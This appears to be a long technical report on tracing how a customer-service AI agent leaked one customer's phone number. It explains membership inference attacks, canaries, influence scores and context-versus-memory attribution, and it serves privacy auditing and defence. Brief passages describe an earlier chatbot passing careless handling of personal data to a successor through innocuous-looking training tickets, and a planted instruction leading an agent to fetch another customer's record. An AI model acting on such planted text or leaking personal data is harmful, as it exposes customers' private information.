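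This could affect the shop if an earlier chatbot wrote some of its old tickets. If that chatbot was careless with personal data and came from the same base model as the new one, the new chatbot could pick up the carelessness from tickets that contain no personal data. Searching the tickets for phone numbers, running a safety classifier on them and reading them would all find nothing wrong.

Gradients might still provide a clue, since they reflect how an example changes the model and do not depend on the example's apparent meaning. Reddy and colleagues' result with insecure code is encouraging, but a programmer can see the flaws in that code. If the trait is spread over thousands of examples, each one may also have too little influence to stand out from the noise.

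Testing all the data from one origin as a group is more promising. The shop could fine-tune once without the tickets the old chatbot wrote, and once without an equal number of tickets written by people. A difference between the two models would suggest that the chatbot's tickets contributed to the behaviour, even if no individual ticket looked suspicious.

### Using the scores for one leak or a general tendency

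For a single leak, retraining is more reliable than the scores and may be affordable. Suppose a search finds B's number in three tickets. The engineer fine-tunes the model again without any of the three, and once more without three random tickets as a control. The original and both retrained models then each answer 200 prompts that resemble A's message, with no phone numbers in the context. If the number appears in 14 answers from the original model, 13 from the control and none from the model trained without B's tickets, the model almost certainly needed those tickets to leak the number from its weights. This doesn't prove that the number in A's email came from the weights, because another source could have supplied it in that run.

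Influence scores become useful if the search finds nothing, since the model may have combined parts of several tickets or the number may appear in a form that the search missed. The engineer can read the 50 highest-scoring tickets and retrain the model without any plausible group of them. Without the retraining, a high score means only that a ticket resembles the output in some way that affects the model's behaviour.

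The evidence is stronger for a general tendency. In experiments by Reddy et al., Paulo et al. and Kowal et al., removing high-scoring data changed how often models misbehaved, and in the first two it worked better than random removal. The changes were often modest, so the shop would need several training runs for each version of the dataset to tell an effect from chance. Even a clear effect would show only that the removed group contributed to the tendency, not that any one ticket was responsible.

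All the gradient methods require the model's weights as well as the training examples. The retraining test requires only another fine-tuning run, which a company that rents its model may still be able to order from the vendor.

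## Testing whether leaked text was in the training data

The shop can search its own tickets to find out whether B's number was in the fine-tuning data. But the vendor had already trained the model on far more text. If B runs a business, for example, that text may include a web page with the same number. The shop can't search the vendor's data, so it has to test the model instead.

Three questions are easy to confuse here:

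- Was the text in the training data?
- Can the model reproduce the text without seeing it in the context?
- Did this particular output come from the model's memory of the text?

A model may be unable to reproduce text from its training data. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a strong test to rank texts by how likely they were to have been in a model's training data. Of the 1,000 top-ranked texts, 713 had been in it. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text. Even for the most easily extracted of the 713, the model had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of writing the next 50 tokens correctly, so someone would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing them once. Conversely, a model that can reproduce B's number from its weights may still have copied it from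 the session cache when it wrote to A.

### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the leaked text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, looks for long word-for-word matches between a response from the institute's OLMo models and their training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a similar search before an experiment on OLMo 2. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of the model's training data for text from documents that the model was not supposed to have seen, and removed 156 documents that shared a passage of at least 40 words with the training data.

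Requiring matches to be at least 40 words long avoids chance matches, but it would miss a phone number. Searching for the digits alone may turn up an identical order number, so the engineer has to read each match.

A match shows that the model could have learned the text from its training data, but not that the output came from there. Later training can overwrite much of what a model learned from a document. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted early in a training stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect by the end of that stage. Finding no match is more conclusive, because if the search covered all the training data and every format of the number, the model almost certainly didn't memorise it.

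### Scoring a text without the training data

*Membership inference* is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Researchers usually call these tests attacks, because they can reveal private information. Most rely on the fact that training raises the probability a model gives to its training texts. The simplest test calculates the average log-probability of the text's *L* tokens,

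LL(*x*) = (1/*L*) × the sum of log *p*(*x*ₜ | the tokens before *x*ₜ),

and flags the text as a *member* of the training data if the result is above a threshold. (The loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so this is often called a loss threshold.) Its weakness is that predictable text also scores highly. A ticket that says "Thank you for your help" will pass whether or not the model has seen it.

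*Min-K% probability*, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, averages only the least likely *K*% of tokens:

Min-K%(*x*) = (1/|*E*|) × the sum of log *p*(*x*ₜ | the tokens before *x*ₜ) over the tokens in *E*,

where *E* contains those least likely tokens. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while training makes such words less surprising. Suppose two tickets have ten tokens each. In a ticket from the training data, every token has a log-probability of −1. In an unseen ticket, eight tokens have −0.5 and two have −3. Both tickets average −1, but their Min-20% scores are −1 and −3.

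The *likelihood-ratio attack*, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, allows for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others. The tester trains many *reference models* on random samples of similar data, so that some samples include the text *x* and others don't. If the target model gives *x* a score *s*, the test statistic is

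Λ(*x*) = *p*(*s* | trained with *x*) / *p*(*s* | trained without *x*).

The tester estimates both probabilities by fitting a normal curve to each group's scores. Suppose the models trained with a ticket give it an average log-probability of −1.9, those trained without it give −2.1, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model gives −1.95, then Λ = e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125) ≈ 2.7. This score is about 2.7 times as likely if the ticket was in the training data as if it was not.

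Training many models takes a lot of compute. A version that needs less uses one reference model and subtracts its average log-probability from the target's. The shop already has a model it could use as the reference, the one from before fine-tuning.

### How often a positive result is right

Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers should judge membership inference tests by how many members (texts that were in the training data) they find at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier tests found few members at such rates, and the team's own test, LiRA, found about ten times as many.

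The table shows how much this rate matters if 1% of 100,000 texts were in the training data and a test finds 10% of those.

| False positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged text is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 91% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a positive result is therefore right only about half the time. The starting probability matters just as much. If half of the texts were in the training data, a positive result from the same test would be right 99% of the time. If the starting probability is 1%, the likelihood ratio of 2.7 in the LiRA example raises it only to about 2.7%.

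### Results when members and non-members are alike

Several papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for tests without reference models. They typically used texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. A test can do well on such data by recognising newer topics. In 2024, Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the best reported tests on several of these benchmarks. In the same year, Duan and colleagues found that tests often barely beat random guessing when members and non-members came from the same distribution.

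*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for the Pythia models, whose training and test texts are random samples from the same collection, the Pile. The loss threshold and Min-K% both had AUCs of 0.54 to 0.56.

Hayes and colleagues tried LiRA, a stronger test than these, on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on one pass through a random sample of web text. They trained more than 4,000 reference models and used 128 for each main test. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. The result for an individual text was often unstable, because training with a different random seed could reverse it.

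The test worked better when the model had trained on the same data more than once. When a model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A larger model reached 0.797 after ten passes. This matters for the shop because fine-tuning often makes several passes through a small dataset.

Banaei and colleagues tested a model they trained by re-running a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training with 7,814 extra documents. They chose each extra document by coin flip from a pair similar in length, source and difficulty, and left the other out. The published OLMo 2 model, which had seen the same data in the same order without the extra documents, served as the ideal reference.

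Their main results cover 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts that the model saw at most once. Without a reference model, the loss threshold had an AUC of 0.519 and Min-K% had 0.527. The best such test reached 0.566, and none found more than 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Reference models helped:

| Reference model | AUC | Pairs needed to detect training on a collection |
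|---|---|---|
| The model before this training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| The same recipe with the data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same run without the extra documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column is for an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false positive rate. Even with the ideal reference, the basic test found only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Evidence about a collection is much stronger, because small effects on individual documents add up. The shop could probably show that a model had trained on its tickets as a group much more easily than it could show that one particular ticket was among them.

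*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to existing tests that limits the expected share of false positives among flagged texts. This reduces false accusations, but it can't strengthen a weak signal. When Banaei and colleagues set a 5% limit with a standard statistical method, the basic test flagged none of the texts that were in the training data, even when they made up half the candidates.

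Forum posts and repeated documents were easier to detect, and both exceptions matter for the shop. With the ideal reference and a separate threshold for each source, the test found 52% of the forum posts, compared with 5.5% of the scientific papers. Support tickets are also short and formulaic, so their detection rate may be closer to that of the posts. The test found 6% of papers that the model had seen once, 14% of those it had seen twice, 41% of those it had seen four times and 79% of those it had seen eight times. The last three figures each come from only about 100 pairs, so they are uncertain.

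### Tests that use only the model's replies

The loss threshold, Min-K% and LiRA usually need token probabilities, which many vendors don't provide. Newer tests estimate membership from the model's replies alone.

Hallinan and colleagues' *N-gram coverage* prompts the model to continue the first half of a text, usually 50 times. It then measures how much of the real second half appears in each continuation as matching word sequences and takes the highest score.

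*SimMIA*, which Yi and Li (2026) introduced in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, prompts the model for one word at a time so that an early mistake doesn't affect the rest. For each position, it samples the next word repeatedly and measures how similar the samples are in meaning to the real word. It then places several known non-members (texts that weren't in the training data) before the text and repeats the process. The test relies on the assumption that adding these texts lowers the scores of members more than those of non-members.

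*WPMIA*, from Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, uses similar samples to estimate the log-probability of the whole text. It makes one estimate with no added text (LL₀), one after known non-members (LLₙ) and one after known members (LLₘ). The score is

(LLₙ − LLₘ) / LL₀,

and a higher score suggests membership.

The reported results look impressive until one checks the dates.

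| Test | Model | Members | Non-members | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram coverage | GPT-4o | Wikipedia articles from before 2017 | Different articles from after March 1, 2024 | 0.83 |
| N-gram coverage | GPT-4o | Article summaries as of 2016 | The same summaries, updated in 2024 or later | 0.55 |
| N-gram coverage | Pythia, four sizes | Training texts from the Pile | Test texts from the Pile | 0.53–0.54 |
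| SimMIA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wikipedia events added in 2015–2016 | Events added in March–September 2025 | 0.87 |
| WPMIA | GPT-5-Chat | Same as for SimMIA | Same as for SimMIA | 0.91 |
| WPMIA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same as for SimMIA | Same as for SimMIA | 0.66 |

GPT-4o's score falls almost to chance when both groups cover the same topics. Part of this drop may occur because old and new versions of a summary can share wording, which makes them harder to tell apart. But the Pile result, which involves no difference in dates, is just as low. Hallinan and colleagues also scored 0.84 to 0.91 with GPT-3.5 models on passages from books, but the members came from famous works and the non-members from books published after 2023.

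In the tests of SimMIA and WPMIA on commercial models, the members are more than eight years older than the non-members. WPMIA may be especially sensitive to this gap, because the known members it places before a text are also old and the known non-members are also new. A passage from 2025 probably makes other text from 2025 easier to predict, whatever the model trained on. Niu and colleagues found that WPMIA's AUC on an older Wikipedia benchmark with a similar date gap fell from 0.85 to 0.57 when they instead used correctly labelled members and non-members from GitHub. They attribute the drop to the change of subject, but it could also have happened because the test relies partly on dates.

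Both methods also did fairly well on a benchmark drawn from the Pile, with average AUCs of 0.69 to 0.73. However, the version of the benchmark used leaves out non-members that share many short word sequences with the training data, so members and non-members differ in ways besides membership. The loss threshold scored 0.72 to 0.74 on this version, but was close to chance on Hallinan and colleagues' sample of the Pile.

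The scores can also be hard to reproduce. Yi and Li reported an AUC of 0.87 for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5, but Niu and colleagues got 0.61 when they ran it on the same benchmark. Testing about 240 short texts with WPMIA took nearly 240,000 requests per model and cost $78 to $267. None of these results would justify telling B that the number was in a commercial model's training data.

### Whether a test can prove training use

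*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem goes beyond weak tests. To convince a judge, the owner of a text must show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer hadn't trained on the text. Measuring that rate requires similar texts that the developer definitely didn't use. Texts from after the training cutoff are less similar because they differ in date, and similar texts from before it may have been in the training data. Retraining the model without the disputed text would solve the problem, but usually only the developer can do that.

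In the OLMo 2 experiment, training on a scientific paper once raised its average log-probability by 0.0232 per token relative to a matched paper that the model had not seen. But the average for unseen papers also rose, by 0.0421, because the model had trained on similar papers. Without the matched comparison, someone could easily mistake this larger effect for proof that the model had seen a particular paper.

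*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a court dispute over such a test might go. An auditor presents a positive test as evidence that a company used someone's data. The company then shows that the test also flags many similar records that the company never used. Support tickets often share a template, so a test might flag B's ticket because the model had trained on tickets from other customers.

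One reply is to choose the text at random in advance. A *canary* is a random string that someone plants in data to find out later whether a model trained on it. Suppose the owner draws a code from *N* equally likely codes and publishes it before the developer collects the data. If the model never trained on the code, it has no information about which one the owner drew. The real code is then equally likely to have any rank when the model scores all *N*, so

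P(the real code ranks in the top *k*) = *k*/*N*.

The false positive rate is now known without retraining. If the model wasn't trained on the real code, the chance that the code ranks first among 1,000 candidates is 1 in 1,000. Banaei and colleagues' coin flip uses the same principle with two candidates per pair. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept canaries as sound evidence, along with watermarks, which are hidden random patterns in the data.

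They also accept *verbatim extraction*, in which the model reproduces the text itself. A model is very unlikely to write a long, specific passage by chance. If seven digits of a phone number are unpredictable, a guess has a 1 in 10 million chance of being right. If the model writes B's number in 3 of 200 replies to prompts that contain B's name but no phone number, guessing is not a plausible explanation. The shop should still prompt for the numbers of customers who were not in the training data, to check that the replies don't come from a cache or a search.

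Extracting the number shows that the model learned it from some training text, but that text could be B's public web page rather than a support ticket. Failing to extract it is only weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data, since Hayes and colleagues couldn't realistically extract any of the 713 training examples that their test had identified.

### Fine-tuning data

Membership tests tend to work better on fine-tuning data, which is smaller than pretraining data and is often repeated several times during training. The shop can search its own tickets, but an outside auditor may have only the model and a copy of B's ticket.

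*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model with the original by subtracting the fine-tuned model's loss on each token from the original model's. A positive difference means that fine-tuning made the token easier to predict. The average difference can be misleading, because fine-tuning also makes common terms in the field much easier to predict in texts that the model has never seen. The method therefore slides a short window along the text and counts how often the total difference inside it is positive. In this invented example, each ticket has eight tokens and the window covers three.

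| Ticket | Differences in loss | Average | Windows with a positive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the fine-tuning data | 0.2 for every token | 0.20 | 6 of 6 |
| Not in the fine-tuning data | 5.0 for the third token, a product name, and −0.1 for the others | 0.54 | 3 of 6 |

The windows rank the right ticket first, unlike the average. The full method combines several window sizes. Across eleven datasets, it had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier test. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2%, so it would still miss most individual tickets. In the experiment the paper describes in most detail, the non-members were held-out texts from the same dataset, which avoids the problem with dates.

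*Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's replies. GPT-4 writes four multiple-choice questions about a text, and the test classifies the text as training data if the model answers at least two correctly. The evaluation used six models fine-tuned on half of each of four datasets, with the other half held out. The average AUC for telling the two halves apart was 0.873. In a separate comparison, the AUC was 0.880 for questions about text but 0.755 for questions about numbers, so the test may be less reliable for leaked phone numbers.

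The two-answer threshold is also far too low to support an accusation. If each of the four questions has four options, a model that guesses will get at least two right 26% of the time. Requiring four correct answers lowers this to 0.4%, but a model may know some answers from another source.

Hallinan and colleagues' results on fine-tuning data warrant more caution. Their N-gram coverage test scored 0.72 to 0.85 on the TÜLU models, but the non-members came from datasets the developers had decided not to use, so the test may have partly detected which dataset a text came from.

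### Retrieval databases

The shop can also check whether the retriever's document store contained B's old ticket by searching the store directly. An outsider can ask the agent about a detail that appears only in that ticket, or quote part of the ticket and ask for the next sentence. This is often easier than testing whether the model was trained on the ticket, because the retriever puts the ticket's exact words into the context. A refusal or a wrong answer doesn't show that the ticket is absent, since the retriever may have ranked other passages higher or the agent may have followed a privacy rule.

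A correct answer doesn't show whether the detail came from the store or from the weights. The shop can check by deleting the ticket from the store and asking again, which takes minutes and requires no retraining. Before asking again, it also has to clear any caches and memory notes that might hold a copy. If the model still gives the detail with an empty context, it must have learned it in training. The test covers only the store's current contents, so the shop needs an old copy of the index to find out what the store contained when A received the email.

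### A different canary in each source

B's real number is the same wherever it appears, so the shop can't tell from the digits in A's email where they came from. The shop can avoid this problem by inventing a customer, T, and giving T a different random number in each part of the pipeline.

| Where the shop puts the number | Last four digits of T's number | What it means if another customer receives it |
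|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuning ticket | 3817 | The model memorised it |
| An old ticket in the document store | 6042 | The retriever supplied it |
| T's order record | 9275 | A tool returned T's record |
| T's entry in the session cache | 1586 | The code mixed up two sessions |

The shop then sends the agent many messages like A's from other test accounts and searches the replies for all four numbers. The full numbers should have enough random digits to rule out a coincidence, and should not belong to real people. T's order record may leak because the lookup tool returns it by mistake or because a planted instruction makes the agent request it. The trace shows which order the agent requested.

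The shop has to add the training canary to the tickets before the next fine-tuning run. One copy may leave too weak a trace to detect, so the shop could invent several customers whose tickets appear once, four times or sixteen times. If the model leaks only the numbers that appear sixteen times, the training data is a less likely source for a leaked real number that appears in a single ticket. If the shop can't see token probabilities, it can ask the fine-tuned model to pick each of 20 training canaries from four random options. A model that was only guessing would get 12 or more right in fewer than one in 1,000 such tests.

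These tests show which parts of the pipeline can leak a number and how often, but they can't prove which part leaked B's number. If only T's cache number reaches other customers, the cache is the most likely source of the original leak, as long as the shop hasn't changed the pipeline since then. If two of the numbers leak, the shop has two faults to fix and will need the trace of A's run to tell which one exposed B's number.

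## Telling the model's memory from its context

Suppose the shop finds B's number in both a ticket in the fine-tuning data and an old ticket that the retriever put into the context of A's run. The model could have recalled the number from the first or copied it from the second, and A would have received the same email either way.

Context attribution is misleading when the model can also produce the leaked number from its weights. In the earlier example, deleting the retrieved ticket lowered the probability of B's digits from 0.80 to 0.02, a fall of 5.3 in the log-odds. If the model had also memorized the digits, the same deletion might lower the probability only to 0.78, a fall of 0.1. As with any two causes that are each enough for the leak, that low score would show only that the model could produce the digits without the ticket, not that it did not use the ticket. Retraining without the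 fine-tuning ticket, while the retrieved one stays in the context, would likewise make the weights seem uninvolved.

A positive membership test doesn't help either, because the shop already knows from its search that the ticket was in the training data.

### Attribution scores when the model already knows the answer

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether attribution scores can distinguish the two sources. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Each comes with six passages, three from a collection on which they fine-tuned the models and three from a collection they held out. They built it in four steps:

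1. Split both collections into overlapping passages of 500 tokens.
2. For each question, retrieve the ten passages in each collection that are closest in meaning to the question and its correct answer.
3. Have GPT-4o score these for relevance from 0 to 10, and keep the best three from each collection.
4. Shuffle the six passages and have GPT-4o join them into one readable document, with a marker at the start of each.

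The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning added knowledge, raising accuracy without any passages from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

Three of the four attribution methods, ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, score a passage by how the response's probability changes when text is removed or shown alone. The fourth, TokenShapley, compares the model's internal representations of the response and the passages. None of them labels a passage's source, so Trinh and colleagues added a rule. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as a context source if it receives at least a sixth of the total positive score. If it receives less, the researchers assume the model's weights already covered its content. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also depends on how well the model can reproduce the response with no context.

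They applied these rules to questions that the fine-tuned model, but not the original, answered correctly without passages. All four methods labelled about half of the passages correctly, no better than guessing. The best result was 52%, for TokenShapley on Llama. The AUC was also about 0.5, so changing the threshold didn't help.

Fine-tuning also changed which passages ranked highest. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.33.

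These results are a good reason not to conclude from a low score that the model used its memory. They are weaker evidence about whether the methods can detect the source of an answer, because the labels record which collection a passage came from, and a model can still get its answer by reading a passage it has seen before. Trinh and colleagues also describe the scored questions and answers as drawn from the fine-tuning data. If the model had learned the answers, it would not have needed either kind of passage, and removing text could not have distinguished the two kinds.

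They argue that a good method should give a supporting passage a high score even if its content is already in the model's memory. That suits someone checking an answer against its evidence. But an engineer who wants to know whether deleting the old ticket will stop the leak needs a low score in this case, because the model can still produce the ticket's content from memory.

### Comparing hidden states with and without the passage

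Other methods look for the difference inside the model. At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token. Two runs can produce the same words from different hidden states.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, introduced Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), which they named after a theory of how people distinguish things they perceived from things they imagined. CRM runs the model once with a passage and once without it. At each selected layer ℓ, it takes the hidden state of the last token in both runs and computes

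shift(ℓ) = (*h*₍with₎ − *h*₍without₎) · *v*,

where *v* is the direction in which such differences vary most across 100 sample passages. If the difference is (3, 1) and *v* is (0.8, 0.6), the shift is 3.0. The shifts from about 10 to 23 layers go into a simple classifier, which predicts whether the passage was in the model's training data.

Across nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best likelihood test for each model, such as Min-K%. Adding features based on the models' outputs to the hidden states made almost no difference.

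Yu and colleagues state that CRM does not certify the source of any single answer. It detects whether a passage was familiar to the model, which means the model could have recalled it, not that it did. The model may read a familiar passage from its context, and an unfamiliar passage may resemble something the model learned elsewhere. Even with a perfect CRM score for B's ticket, the shop would therefore learn only what it had already found by searching the tickets.

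### A date gap as a rival explanation

It is also doubtful that CRM detects familiarity. Its main test set is WikiMIA, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) built from Wikipedia articles about events in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. The members are from before 2017, and the non-members were created after January 1, 2023. (Yu and colleagues give the second date as February 2018.) A date gap like this can inflate a membership test's score.

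In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a classifier on word counts alone. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false positive rate without using any language model. A passage about 2023 in the context changes a model's hidden states differently from one about 2012, whatever the model was trained on.

Yu and colleagues checked some other explanations. Replacing the non-members with articles closer in topic to the members changed the AUC by no more than 0.06 in three models. Shuffling the labels lowered it to 0.50, so the classifier was not merely fitting noise. Neither check removes the date gap, because the replacement articles were also recent.

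A second problem is that WikiMIA works only for models trained between the two periods, and all nine models came out in 2024. They may have trained on many of the supposed non-members, which would help explain why the likelihood tests did so badly. Min-K% had averaged 0.72 on the older models that Shi and colleagues tested. If the newer models had seen both groups, a high CRM score would have to reflect something other than training.

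CRM also did well on BookMIA, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.97, but that dataset has the same flaw. Its non-members are books first published in 2023, and the word-count classifier scored 0.914. The classifier still scored 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test sets.

On a third benchmark, MIMIR, CRM fell to chance, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.55. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) built MIMIR for *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* by sampling members and non-members from the same sources, using the training and test sets of the Pile. This contradicts Yu and colleagues' explanation that the two groups come from different collections and that this hides the signal. Different collections would also have made the groups easier to separate.

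The date gap is a simpler explanation, since CRM works on WikiMIA and BookMIA, which have one, and fails on MIMIR, which doesn't. But the failure on MIMIR doesn't prove that CRM can't detect familiarity. *Gap-K%* (2026) describes MIMIR as designed for models trained on the Pile, and we don't know that these nine were. Most developers train on Wikipedia, so the models had probably seen articles from both groups, which would make the labels meaningless.

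A fair test needs a model whose training order is public. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compares texts that a model saw before a certain training step with texts due to come after it. Classifiers given only the text find no difference between the two groups. On Pile-trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the membership tests in the paper had an AUC significantly above 0.5. If CRM beat chance on such a split, that would be evidence of familiarity.

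### Probes trained on answers with a known source

A more direct approach is to make a model answer from a known source and train a classifier to recognise the resulting hidden states. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) did this with Wikipedia passages and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

They first tested whether a model could supply a name from a passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. The name was therefore never available from both memory and the passage. Each prompt ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called". The procedure produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model.

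Earlier probes were trained on passages that contradicted the model's knowledge, and the source of each answer was inferred from which answer the model chose. A probe trained this way may learn to recognise how the model resolves a contradiction rather than where its answer came from.

The table shows results for a linear probe that reads the hidden states at the first generated token.

| Test | Result |
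|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | F1 of 0.91–0.92 |
| Passage contains a fact the model doesn't know (SQuAD) | 92–99.6% attributed to context |
| No passage (WebQuestions) | 95.5–99.6% attributed to memory |
| Known fact with an unrelated passage | 92% attributed to memory |
| Known fact with an unrelated passage that includes the answer's words | 0.72, where 1 is perfect |
| Passage contradicts a known fact | F1 of 0.77–0.81 |
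| Both the passage and memory contain the answer | 87.1% attributed to context |

Applying the probe at the last token of the name and using a slightly more complex classifier raised the best F1 on the first test to 0.96. Classifiers given only the passages' text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains part of the result but not most of it.

The high scores on SQuAD and WebQuestions don't by themselves show transfer, because a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would also do well on both. The results with unrelated passages largely rule out that explanation. In the next row, where the answer's words appeared in an unrelated passage, the linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and the more complex classifier's to 0.54. This is more worrying for the shop, because an old ticket containing B's digits could similarly push a probe towards "context" even if the model had recalled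 them.

The last row matches the shop's case, but there is no independent way to check it. The 87.1% may mean that models usually copy when they can, or that the probe responds to an answer being available in the context. Brink and colleagues use the figure only to show that the probe doesn't simply detect whether the model has learned a fact.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, found the same ambiguity in a different experiment. Their models answered "Paris" after reading either a supporting document or an irrelevant one. When they transferred the stored internal state for the question and answer from one run to the other, the source the model later named switched in every eligible run. They caution that this state may reflect which evidence was available rather than which the model used.

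A signal can also be easy to read from a model but have little influence on its output. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) studied how models respond to a false claim that the prompt presents either as certain or as a rumour. A direction in the hidden states learned from questions about countries almost perfectly separated the two presentations in questions about states, and vice versa. Yet changing the hidden states along these directions at any single layer barely affected whether the model's answer followed the claim.

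Directions also lost much of their effect on a new subject. On questions about materials, a direction learned from questions about colours closed 9% of the difference between the two presentations, while one learned from questions about materials closed 57%. A probe trained on Wikipedia may therefore work poorly on support tickets. Brink and colleagues excluded numbers from their examples, so we can learn little about phone numbers from their results. Each model needs its own probe, and using one requires access to the model's weights.

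### Changing the number in the passage

The shop can avoid most of these problems by making the two sources disagree. The engineer restores A's run to the point just before the model writes the email and runs it in three versions, perhaps 50 times each:

- with the context unchanged, as a control
- without the retrieved ticket
- with a made-up number in place of B's number in that ticket

The made-up number should have the same format as the original, and the rest of the ticket should stay the same, because small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In one model that Shih and colleagues tested, the share of answers that followed a false claim was 0.14 when the prompt called the claim an unverified rumour and 0.90 when the prompt said it was definitely true.

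The number of times a claim appears in the context can matter too. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave a model invented medical evidence that treated a toaster as a therapy. After about six mentions, the model's hidden states for "toaster" resembled those for real treatments. If B's number appears three times in the ticket, the engineer should replace all three copies and not add a fourth. They should also search the rest of the context, since a copy in an order record or the agent's notes could be mistaken for the model's memory.

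One run of each version is not enough. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that answers switched between stored facts and contradictory ones in the prompt, with accuracy close to the 50% baseline. Even if B's number never appears in 50 runs without the ticket, the true rate at which it appears could be as high as about 6%.

The table shows the four possible patterns, assuming that the control leaks B's number and that no other copy is in the context.

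| Without the ticket | With the made-up number | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No number | Made-up number | The model copies from the ticket and shows no sign of knowing B's number |
| B's number | B's number | The model can recall the number and prefers its memory to the ticket |
| B's number | Made-up number | Either source can supply a number, and the model copies when the ticket is there |
| No number | B's number | The model knows the number but needs the ticket to prompt it |

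In the first pattern, the retrieved ticket almost certainly supplied the number in A's email, and restricting the search to A's own tickets should stop this leak. In the second, that fix would not be enough, and the shop would have to retrain the model or filter its output.

The third pattern makes copying the more likely explanation for A's email but doesn't prove it. The test creates a conflict that didn't exist in the original run, where the ticket and the weights held the same number. Brink and colleagues cite evidence that a model processes knowledge from its context and knowledge from its weights in largely separate parts, and that both can be active together, so both may have contributed to the number in the email. The shop has to repair both sources either way, because the model can still recall the number without the ticket.

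If the engineer can see token probabilities, these can reveal memory that doesn't show in the model's replies. With the made-up number in the ticket, the engineer compares the probability of B's digits with that of several other made-up numbers that appear nowhere. A model with no memory of B's number should give them all similar probabilities. If B's digits are clearly more probable, this suggests that the model remembers the number, even if it copies the one in the ticket every time.

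In the fourth pattern, B's memorised number appears only when the context includes a retrieved ticket with a different number. This may be because the ticket also contains B's name and complaint, which prompt the model to recall the memorised text. The engineer can check by deleting only the number from the retrieved ticket. If the model still fills in B's memorised number, the rest of the ticket is enough to prompt the recall, and keeping the ticket out of the context should stop the leak in runs like A's. Retraining without the memorised ticket may not stop it, because the model could still copy B's real number from the retrieved ticket.

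## What can be established without access to the system

Customer A, a journalist A forwards the email to, and an auditor without the shop's cooperation can only write to the agent and read its replies. Those replies provide even less information than a log of every component's output.

| Hidden from an outsider | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The agent's instructions may tell it to include contact details |
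| Retrieved passages | A second question may bring up different tickets |
| Tool results | The email doesn't show whose record the lookup returned |
| Model version | The shop or its vendor can change the model without notice |
| Retries | The checking agent may have rejected several drafts before it approved this one |

Retries can make a fault look much rarer than it is. Suppose the model puts another customer's number in 20% of its drafts, the checking agent catches 90% of those, and the model writes a new draft after each rejection. Only 2.4% of the emails sent will contain a wrong number (0.02 / 0.82).

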